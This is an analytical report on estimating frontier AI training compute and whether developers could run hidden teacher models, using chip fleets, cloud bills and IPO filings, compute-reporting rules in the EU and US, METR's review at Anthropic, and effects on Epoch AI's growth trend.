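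The largest developers' fleets cannot grow faster than the world's chip supply for long. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025. Starting from 20%, they would have about 80% within five years if their fleets kept growing fourfold a year while the world total tripled each year. The ceilings on their training compute would then have to grow more slowly, in line with the industry's.

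### Estimates of the runs made in 2026

Ryan Greenblatt guessed around 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos in a forum post called *My picture of the present in AI*. A commenter found the figure reasonable for both Mythos and OpenAI's Spud, and supplied the arithmetic.

The commenter starts from a total of 1–2 gigawatts for each company in late 2025 and assumes that 300 megawatts of it went to one pre-training run. That could power about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Either cluster would peak at about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second at 8-bit precision, which the commenter thinks frontier developers now use for pre-training. Three months at 40% utilisation gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

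The power assumption is plausible. For Anthropic, 300 megawatts would be about a fifth of the 1.4 gigawatts in OpenAI's memo, a share at the low end of the range for GPT-4.5. The speed assumption is more doubtful. Meta's figure for Llama 4 was about 20% of the 8-bit peak, and at that rate the same cluster would do about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, not much more than Grok 4. At the 21% of the 16-bit peak in the Beam report, it would do 3.3 × 10²⁶, less than Grok 4. Whether these models set a new record depends on how efficiently their developers trained them, which neither company has published.

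The calculation is one analyst's inference from public information about power and chips, and nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI has confirmed it. It adds little independent support to Greenblatt's figure, because both start from the same information about Anthropic's compute. Such forecasts can also change a lot. An earlier forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, used 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a hypothetical model trained in 2026, three times the later estimate.

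The same post also describes a limit on training data. It assumes that a mixture-of-experts model with a very small share of active parameters trains best on about 240 tokens per active parameter. A run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would then need about 1.7 trillion active parameters and 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, held an estimated 240 trillion tokens before 2023, including poor-quality text. Developers can make up some of the difference by training on the same text several times, and reinforcement learning doesn't need new web text. A company with enough chips for a run of this size might still conclude that it lacked the data to make the run worthwhile.

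### What a ceiling cannot show

A ceiling gives the largest run a company could have made, and companies often make much smaller ones. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 and said it would use it to train frontier models. A 90-day run on the whole cluster would have used 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but Epoch AI does not know whether Meta ever used the full cluster for one run. Meta's Behemoth used 32,000 chips and about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Behemoth was Meta's largest model, the ceiling was about five times too high as an estimate of that model's training compute.

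A more accurate chip count would reduce the uncertainty in the upper limit on a company's training compute, but it would not show how the company divided its chips between large runs, small experiments and answering customers' questions.

The ceiling is more useful for developers with few chips. In 2024, xAI trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle. A cluster of that size can do about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilisation, about a tenth of the estimate for Grok 4. If a developer today had no more hardware than that, it could not have a secret model larger than the recorded frontier, however good its released models were. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) so far covers only the five large American companies. Ruling out a hidden record at a Chinese developer would require a comparable estimate of its chips.

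## Inferring hidden runs from spending

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so their cloud bills include the cost of every model they train, released or not. Some of these bills have become public through leaks to journalists and the filings companies must make before they sell shares. Outsiders can estimate how much computing a bill covers and subtract what the released models used.

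### From dollars to operations

Dividing a bill by the hourly price of a chip gives chip-hours, and the rest of the calculation is the chip-time method again:

training compute = (spending ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

Suppose a company spends $500 million on one run and pays $2 an hour for each H100. It gets 250 million H100-hours, or 9 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. At a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP per second per chip and 35% utilisation, the run uses about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On these assumptions, a dollar buys about 6.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $800 million.

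Two dollars per H100-hour is a reasonable price for 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4, $490 million and 246 million H100-hours, imply almost exactly that price. OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill implies about the same. Epoch AI puts the bill at $16 billion, based on media reports, and OpenAI's fleet could have supplied about 7.9 billion H100-hours that year if it grew steadily between Epoch AI's year-end estimates.

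The result still depends heavily on the assumed price and utilisation. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses GPU prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and utilisation of 15% to 35%. Across those ranges, $500 million buys from 8.9 × 10²⁵ to 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its utilisation range is lower than Epoch's usual 30–50% because it assumes H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but slower memory and slower connections between chips.

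For reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu assume 5–20% in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix. The same amount of reinforcement learning would cost about three times as much at the middle of the lower range as at the middle of the higher one.

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a chip-hour had risen by about 30% that year. At $2.60 an hour, $500 million buys only 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

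### OpenAI's bill for 2024

Epoch AI used the same conversion in reverse, turning the compute of OpenAI's released models into dollars and comparing the total with the company's spending. The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024 and that The Information and The New York Times reported on. They include projections for the last quarter of the year. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference, which is running models for users. It also listed $1 billion for research, one year's share of a cost it was spreading over "multiple years".

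Epoch AI assumed that "multiple" meant two years, which puts the research cost at $2 billion. Outsiders do not know how OpenAI separated training from research, so Epoch added the two costs and got $5 billion of research compute. If OpenAI had spread the research cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion.

Epoch then estimated the cost of the final run behind each released model. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied its estimates of the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly price. Using the middle of each range gives about $390 million. For the other models, it started from estimates of training compute, such as 1–5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o and 10²⁴–10²⁶ FLOP for the video generator Sora Turbo. Together, the final runs came to about $480 million, or 9.6% of research compute spending.

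GPT-4.5 thus accounts for about four-fifths of the cost of the final runs, so an error in its estimate carries over almost fully to their total. If the chip count, duration and price were all at the low ends of Epoch's ranges, GPT-4.5 would have cost about $130 million. If all three were at the high ends, it would have cost about $1.2 billion, which is still only 24% of the research budget. Both combinations are unlikely.

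Epoch compared spending in 2024 with models released up to the end of March 2025, because companies pay for a model several months before they release it. Without the extra quarter, GPT-4.5 would be excluded and the share would fall to about 2%. Epoch was right to include it, since OpenAI probably trained it between May and September 2024. But the unexplained spending would include the cost of any model that OpenAI trained in 2024 and released after March 2025, as well as the cost of any secret teacher.

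### MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their listing documents state how much they spent on research compute. Because both companies publish most of their models, Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of the final runs and compare, again with a one-quarter lag:

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
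| Research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share for final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| Remainder | $4.5 billion | $109 million | $189 million |

Denain and Wu ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation 50,000 times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. In each draw, they applied one price and one utilisation to all the models, assuming that both depend mainly on the market and the period. This widens the range of results, because a price that is too high for one model is too high for all of them, so the errors do not cancel out.

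The largest uncertainty in MiniMax's share comes from Hailuo 02, a video generator whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo family lowers the share to 12.2% (90% interval: 6.4% to 23.5%). This figure understates the true share because the research budget still includes whatever MiniMax spent on developing Hailuo.

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because those companies can copy what works and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not. Denain and Wu draw no conclusion about the cause, because they have only three companies and the error bars on each are wide.

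The figures are shares of spending, not of FLOP, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. If OpenAI's final runs reached 35% utilisation and the rest of its research reached 15%, final runs would account for 9.6% of the spending but about 20% of the FLOP.

### What could fit in the remainder

Of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute, $4.5 billion did not go to the final runs of released models. That remainder would include any hidden teacher, along with experiments, synthetic data, derisking runs, and failed or abandoned runs.

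Among the Chinese companies, MiniMax spent 77% of its research compute on something other than final runs, and Z.ai spent 88%, although neither had the money for a record-breaking secret model. Such a large share is therefore normal, and OpenAI's 90% is weak evidence of a hidden teacher.

The $4.5 billion leaves room for a hidden run. At $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilisation, it buys 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than five times the estimate for Grok 4. But that would take about 2.3 billion H100-hours, and OpenAI's fleet could have supplied only about 1.9 billion in 2024, based on Epoch's year-end estimates. OpenAI may have paid more than $2 an hour, the fleet may have been larger than those estimates, or the investor documents may have overstated the bill. In any of these cases, fleet size gives a better upper limit on a hidden run than spending does.

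The number of chips OpenAI had at the time sets a tighter limit. In mid-2024 it had about 200,000 H100-equivalents. If it divided them the way it divided its budget, about a quarter were serving customers. GPT-4.5 used another 40,000 to 100,000, which left roughly 50,000 to 110,000 for all other research. A second run larger than GPT-4.5 would have needed most of those chips.

OpenAI had more compute available for a hidden run after GPT-4.5 finished. If it had put half of its research chips into one run for the last 90 days of 2024, the run would have used about 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, between six and seven times as much as the largest recorded run at the time, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The lead would have been short, because Grok-3, which used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, came out in February 2025.

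A much smaller hidden run would also have beaten the record. Matching Gemini 1.0 Ultra's 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $80 million, less than 2% of OpenAI's remainder, and matching Grok 4 costs about 18%. Outsiders have no breakdown of research spending detailed enough to rule out a hidden run of either size.

For MiniMax and Z.ai, the same calculation does rule out a record. If each company had spent its entire research budget on one run, at the lowest price and highest utilisation Denain and Wu consider, MiniMax would have reached 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and Z.ai 1.8 × 10²⁶, well below Grok 4. Using the higher peak speed of 8-bit arithmetic would raise Z.ai's figure to 2.7 × 10²⁶, still about half of Grok 4's.

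Z.ai's figure covers only the computing services it bought from others, but the company also owns some equipment. Denain and Wu think its main training and research work relied on the services it bought. The two limits apply only to the periods in the listing documents, and either company may have spent much more since.

Companies sometimes train models for particular customers without offering them to the public. Denain and Wu leave out such models. They think this hardly affects their results because all three companies probably either released their largest models in 2025 or made the private ones by adding a little training to the base of a released model.

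That argument is sensible for commercial models, since a company has little reason to pay for a second large pre-training run to serve a few clients. It does not extend to a teacher model, which the company trains for its own use.

### What the 2026 filings add

Denain and Wu hoped that share offerings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would provide more data of this kind. Anthropic has since provided the most. It filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and has amended it several times. The 17 November version, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is still preliminary.

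Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) subtracts $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and at most $640 million for free users. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, up from about $1.2 billion a year earlier.

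At $2 an hour and 35% utilisation, $5.93 billion buys 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about seven times the estimate for Grok 4. This is a loose upper limit for a hidden run, for the same reasons as at OpenAI. The spending also covers the chips Claude uses to write Anthropic's own code, a large cost unrelated to training. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September.

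Anthropic does not disclose how it divides compute between training, research and serving customers, and describes its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". An outsider also cannot repeat Denain and Wu's method, which subtracts the compute of released models from the total. The prospectus gives the total, but Anthropic's recent models have no compute figures, whereas MiniMax and Z.ai publish enough to estimate theirs.

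Ryan Greenblatt's guess of 10²⁷ FLOP for Claude Mythos Preview can be checked against Anthropic's spending. At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, the run would have cost about $1.6 billion. If Anthropic trained the model mostly between October 2025 and March 2026, that cost had to fit within the company's spending for those six months.

Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Financial Express reports that this was $14.4 billion more than in the same months of 2025, so the 2025 figure was about $4.4 billion. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in all of 2025, which leaves about $2.9 billion for the last quarter. For the first quarter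 of 2026, Epoch AI cites reports of around $3 billion.

A 10²⁷ FLOP run would therefore have taken about a quarter of everything Anthropic spent on compute in those six months. GPT-4.5, on the middle estimate, took about 6% of OpenAI's compute spending for 2024, or about 12% of half a year's spending. Anthropic could have afforded a run at Greenblatt's figure, but it would have spent a larger share of its compute budget on one model than OpenAI did. The cost would fall to about $1 billion if Anthropic matched the 57% utilisation implied by the estimates for Grok 4.

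Anthropic's third quarter shows why a single price per chip-hour can mislead. The company spent about $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, more than in the whole first half. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that $5.0 billion of this was for capacity under short-term commitments. Anthropic says this capacity costs "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts, but does not give either price.

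If, for illustration, short-term capacity cost $4 an hour and the rest cost $2, Anthropic would have bought about 3.7 billion H100-hours that quarter. Dividing the whole bill by $2 would give 4.9 billion, about a third too many. The error would be largest for a company that is short of chips.

SpaceX's filing for its June 2026 public offering revealed a compute contract under which Anthropic would reportedly pay $1.25 billion a month, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). By the time of Anthropic's own prospectus, the two companies had agreed on a rate of about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. These payments help estimate how many chips Anthropic rents, but not what SpaceX spent to train its xAI models.

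OpenAI has filed only confidentially and has put off its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), but its audited accounts for 2025 leaked. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives total costs of $34 billion, with close to half paid to Microsoft. The Microsoft payments are similar to the $16 billion that media reports give for cloud compute, but payments to one supplier don't measure compute, let alone training compute.

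If OpenAI spent half of the $16 billion on research, in line with Epoch's estimate of how it divided its chips, its research budget was about $8 billion. At $2 per chip-hour, that would buy 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Final runs would have cost about $770 million if they took the same share of that budget as in 2024, but no public source confirms that share for 2025. Total spending would be the same if OpenAI had shifted more of its research budget to one large teacher model.

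### Capital expenditure

Capital expenditure is the money companies spend on lasting assets such as chips and data centers. It is the easiest spending figure to find, because the largest buyers are public companies that report it every quarter. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that capital spending on AI would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year, close to 1% of gross world product. Spending by the companies with the largest data centers was growing by about 70% a year.

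These figures are less useful than a cloud bill for inferring individual training runs. The buyer is often not the company that trains the model, so adding up capital spending by developer would credit SpaceX with computing capacity that it rents to Anthropic, and Anthropic with almost none.

Buyers also spend the money well before anyone can use the chips. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of the year. Sellers may also record a sale before a cloud company receives the hardware.

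Much of the capacity in use does not go to frontier models. About half of Google's machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Gemini. At Meta, many chips run recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Outside estimates suggest that Meta split its compute about evenly between recommender systems and frontier AI in mid-2025, before it shifted its priorities towards frontier AI.

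Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's frontier AI division and xAI together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's share was 10–15%. These figures include compute used to serve customers, so the share available for training was smaller.

To see how the uncertainty builds up, suppose a company like Google or Meta has put $100 billion into AI data centers. An outsider who wants to know how much of that could support one training run has to guess at several proportions:

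| Proportion | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Spending that goes on chips, not buildings and power | 50% | 70% |
| Chips already in operation | 60% | 80% |
| Operating chips used by the frontier AI division | 30% | 60% |
| Those chips used for research, not for serving customers | 50% | 70% |
| Research chips used in one run | 10% | 50% |

The range for chips in operation follows from Epoch's installation delays, and the other ranges are illustrative. Multiplying the low values gives $450 million worth of chips in one run, and the high values give about $12 billion, 26 times as much. An outsider still has to guess what the company paid per chip, how long the run lasted and how efficiently the chips worked.

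Future commitments are less closely tied to training runs. By 10 November 2026 Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and some payments run until 2045. Several of the largest contracts require Anthropic to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the chips. Much of the capacity will also serve customers, so the total doesn't show how large a model Anthropic trained in 2026.

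Capital spending is more informative about the industry as a whole. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending 70% more than the year before buys about 2.2 times as much new computing capacity. Epoch AI calculates that once the largest developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, for a leading developer's compute to keep growing fourfold a year.

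## What companies must report, and to whom

A company that trains a hidden teacher model knows how much compute it used far more precisely than outsiders can estimate from chips or spending. Some laws require developers to report training compute, and Anthropic has let an outside evaluator look at its internal figures. Whether either kind of disclosure reveals a teacher model depends on what the rules count, which models they cover and who reads the reports.

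### What the EU counts

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative compute poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes the forward passes that produced synthetic training data, unless the data are public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100.

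The Commission also lets developers leave out some compute, including safety testing, the training of reward models, experiments that helped only by teaching the researchers something, and "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation". The EU total for a student model therefore includes the compute for running the teacher but not for training it. Epoch AI's figures leave out both.

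The Commission's April 2025 consultation draft did not include this exclusion. The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) counted work "directly feeding into the training", with synthetic data as the example, and left out research done before the main pre-training run. It did not mention teacher models in this context, so a developer could have argued for counting their compute or for leaving it out.

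Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law-firm blog, advises that the original model's compute counts for a distilled version too, so a small version of a large model remains a general-purpose model. The final text contradicts this on compute, but the Commission's broad definition of a model gives it some support. The Commission treats everything a developer does downstream of one large pre-training run as work on the same model, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw. A student could therefore count as a later stage of its teacher. That is harder to argue for a student like Llama 4 Maverick, which had its own pre-training run. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

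### Who learns the figure

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. The estimate should be accurate to within 30%, whereas Epoch's most confident rating allows for a threefold error.

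If these rules had applied to GPT-4.5, the Commission could have known about the run some nine months before the public did.

Developers send the notification to the Commission, not to the public. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets, but the list does not have to include compute. Developers also keep technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request. They publish a summary of their training content, which is the public document most likely to mention a teacher model, since text written by a teacher is part of that content.

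These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. This grace period covers nearly every model on Epoch's list of those above 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Teachers that stay inside the company

The EU's duties apply to developers that place a model on the EU market. The Commission says this includes using the model in internal processes that are "essential for providing a product or service to third parties".

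A company that sells a student model could not have made it the same way without the teacher, so distillation might qualify as a process essential to the product. The Act's preamble also supports covering the teacher. It exempts models used only for internal purposes that are not essential to a product, but states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a company could argue that its teacher model is a development tool. In its transitional rules, the Commission also asks developers to notify it if they train a model "with a view to placing the model on the market", and the company never had that aim for its teacher.

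The Commission gives no example involving a teacher. The development exclusion seems the better argument if the teacher only produces training data and is not used afterwards, so a company with such a teacher could make a reasonable case for not notifying anyone. The argument is much weaker if the teacher also does work for customers, such as checking the student's answers before they are sent.

If the Commission disagreed, it could classify the model itself and fine the company for not reporting it, but it would first have to learn that the model existed.

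### Industry and American rules

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by large AI developers, has published its own accounting principles. Its *Issue Brief* recommends counting every operation equally, whatever its precision, and accepting approximations that change the total by less than 5%. It leaves out versions and branches that the developer discarded. Under these principles, if several variants of one pre-trained model pass a threshold, the developer need only report the best of them in a given period, such as six months.

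The Forum's principles don't cover teachers or synthetic data. They count separately trained models as one only if the developer combines them and trains the result, so a teacher and its student would normally count as two. The Forum leaves out discarded branches because the final model contains no information from them. That reason doesn't apply to a teacher, whose purpose is to pass information to the final model.

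Some researchers want stricter rules that count both teachers and discarded branches. Otherwise, a company could stay below a threshold by moving compute from the student's run to the teacher's, or by labelling a compute-heavy part of development as discarded. The main objection is that a developer that trains a student on another company's model cannot know how much compute that model took to train. Counting teachers also brings back double counting, which regulators could avoid by having developers list the teacher separately.

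The 2023 US executive order asked companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including planned ones. A teacher model above that threshold would have been reportable even if the company never released it. The order counted pre-training and post-training compute together, according to Epoch AI and its co-authors, who note that such rules often miss distillation and synthetic data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

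California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in September 2025, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but its definition does not mention teacher models. The act does cover unreleased models. The largest developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using such models internally. These summaries are confidential and need not include a compute figure.

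The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined frontier models to include any model distilled from another frontier model, if the student's compute cost more than $5 million. To know whether the law applied, a company would have had to consider whether its product had a large teacher. Amendments agreed with the governor later brought the Act closer to California's law.

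### One teacher and student under each rule

The invented company from the first section used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train its teacher, 2 × 10²⁵ to run it and 6 × 10²⁴ to train the student. Suppose it also used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of its other research compute, on versions of the two models that it later discarded. The student's reported total would then be:

| Rule | Compute counted | Total (FLOP) |
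|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Student's own training | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2023 US executive order | Student's own training | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| EU, if the teacher's outputs are public | Student's own training | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| EU, if the teacher's outputs are private | Student's training and running the teacher | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Counting teachers | All of the above and training the teacher | 8.6 × 10²⁵ |
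| Counting teachers and discarded branches | All of the above and the discarded versions | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

The totals differ by a factor of about 20. The student exceeds the EU threshold only because the company ran a large teacher to produce private data, and publishing those data would bring the student back below the threshold. The student and teacher together would exceed the American threshold of 10²⁶ only if the rule also counted the discarded versions.

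None of these totals shows how much compute it took to train the teacher. A regulator could estimate the teacher's active parameter count if the company explained its calculation in detail. Running the teacher on 10¹³ tokens took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and each token takes two operations per active parameter, so the teacher must have about one trillion active parameters. To calculate the training compute, the regulator would still need to know how many tokens the teacher was trained on.

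The Commission's list also doesn't cover forward passes that both train a teacher model and generate training data for its student. Maverick's own training was well below the EU threshold. Running its teacher, Behemoth, separately on all of Maverick's training tokens would have added about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to pass the threshold, but Meta mostly reused forward passes from Behemoth's own training. Developers may leave these passes out if they count as training the teacher, but if they count as generating Maverick's training data, Maverick is over the threshold.

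### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held roughly fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, including figures on training compute. METR's own summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, adds that Anthropic broke down its training compute by area. Anthropic also shared measurements of its pre-training and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for future models.

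METR learned of models that the public could not otherwise have counted. HeadTopics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers* reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not yet released. METR refers to them only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. METR also identified an unreleased model from 2022. It is not public whether any of the four was used as a teacher for another model.

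Including unreleased models changes the measured pace of progress. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate was about 1.7 without the latest internal models, and that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a jump at Mythos. These figures measure capability, not compute, but they show that a trend based on released models can lag behind a company's actual progress.

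According to HeadTopics, METR was also confident that the faster progress did not come simply from scaling up training compute. This is the most direct outside evidence about hidden runs at any leading developer, but it concerns a change in compute growth, not the size of the largest run. If Anthropic's training compute grew fivefold a year both before and after October 2025, that growth would not explain a doubling in the pace of progress, but the company's largest run would still be five times bigger after a year. The finding therefore counts against a sudden jump in training compute, while a hidden run of around 10²⁷ FLOP that followed the existing trend remains possible.

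The finding is also compatible with growth in research compute, which a company would use to train a secret teacher. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI doing part of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for their experiments. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles effective labor, progress is 1.46 times as fast, and doubling research compute as well makes it twice as fast. The calculation does not show how Anthropic divided its compute between experiments and large runs.

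Outsiders cannot check much of METR's evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and used it on most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that revealing exactly what drove the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help rivals go faster.

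Anthropic had no obligation to give METR this access, but it has done so more than once. It also shared a private version of its August 2026 risk report, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and non-public material for a similar review in May. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's conclusions depended on it, but Anthropic decided which figures to publish. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of its pace of progress in the following weeks.

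## How far hidden runs could change the trend

Epoch AI's reported growth rate of 5× a year is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of training compute over time. Hidden runs can lower that line, flatten it or leave it unchanged, depending mostly on whether the undercount factor has been changing.

### Level and slope

Taking logarithms turns the undercount factor into a subtraction:

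log(recorded frontier) = log(actual frontier) − log(undercount factor)

If the factor is always 3, recorded compute is always a third of actual compute, and both grow at the same rate. Extending the recorded trend therefore gives the right growth rate but dates that are too late. At 5× a year, compute triples in about eight months, so the actual frontier reaches any given level about eight months before the recorded one.

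The slope is wrong only when the factor changes:

actual growth per year = recorded growth per year × (factor at the end ÷ factor at the start)^(1 / years)

If recorded compute grows 5× a year for two years while the ratio of actual to recorded compute rises from 1 to 3, actual compute grows 5 × √3 ≈ 8.7× a year. If the ratio falls from 3 to 1 instead, actual compute grows only 5 / √3 ≈ 2.9× a year.

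Distillation is a reason to expect the factor to rise, because a company that used to sell its largest model may now keep it as a teacher. But the factor can also drop within months. It was somewhere between 1.3 and 8.6 at the end of 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-4.5, and xAI's Grok-3 brought it back to about 1 in February 2025. Such temporary rises distort the record but have little effect on the slope of a trend measured over several years.

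Delay works the same way. If companies always disclose their largest runs six months late, the recorded frontier at any date is the actual frontier of six months earlier. With growth of 5× a year, the record is too low by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, but its slope is still correct. If the delay instead grew from zero to six months over two years, the record would show only 18 months of growth in those two years, and a recorded 5× a year would mean actual growth of about 8.5× a year.

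### Long and short fits

Epoch fits its line to many models over several years, so errors in the latest ones have a limited effect. Suppose that true growth is 5× a year, that models appear at an even pace over a window of T years, and that every model from the last year has a figure too low by a factor u. An ordinary regression then gives

log(fitted growth) = log(5) − [6(T − 1) / T³] × log(u)

| Window | Fitted growth, u = 2 | Fitted growth, u = 3 | Fitted growth, u = 8 |
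|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.0× | 2.2× | 1.1× |
| 6 years | 4.5× | 4.3× | 3.7× |
| 16 years | 4.9× | 4.9× | 4.8× |

The 5× a year growth rate is fitted to about six years of data. If every model from the last of those years were recorded at a third of its true compute, the fitted rate would fall to 4.3×, still inside Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4× to 6×. A fit that starts in 2010, like the one behind Epoch AI's 4.4× a year, would barely change.

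The change would show up in a two-year fit, but such a fit is too noisy to be much use. For notable models published between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew 4.4× a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5× to 11.8×. Its interval for OpenAI's largest models since 2017 ran from 2.5× to 10.2×. Both intervals include the 8.7× from the example above, so neither fit was precise enough to distinguish that case from ordinary growth.

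The table assumes that the last year's models are listed with compute figures that are too low, as happens when a student model is listed in place of its teacher. A run with no entry has a smaller effect. If 40 models are spread evenly over six years, all on a 5×-per-year trend line, adding one hidden run at the end that used three times the compute on the trend line raises the fitted rate to 5.1× per year. Adding five such runs raises it to 5.5×.

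The record is nearly empty after mid-2025, so the fitted 5× rate would look the same if growth had since stopped or doubled.

### The top-five and running-maximum rules

Epoch's trend uses models that were among the five largest when they came out. If a hidden run belongs in the top five, the list omits it and includes a smaller model instead.

The five largest recorded models are Grok 4, Grok-3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 Behemoth, based on Epoch AI's listed figures and its separate estimate for Grok 4. Their geometric mean is 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a company had hidden a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, including it would push Behemoth out of the top five and raise the mean to 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest value would be 5 times higher, but the mean would be only 2.2 times higher.

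Changing how many top models are counted is a poor test of whether hidden runs affect the trend. Epoch AI found that training compute has grown between 5.15× and 5.44× a year since 2010 for every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20, but a hidden run is missing from all of these groups.

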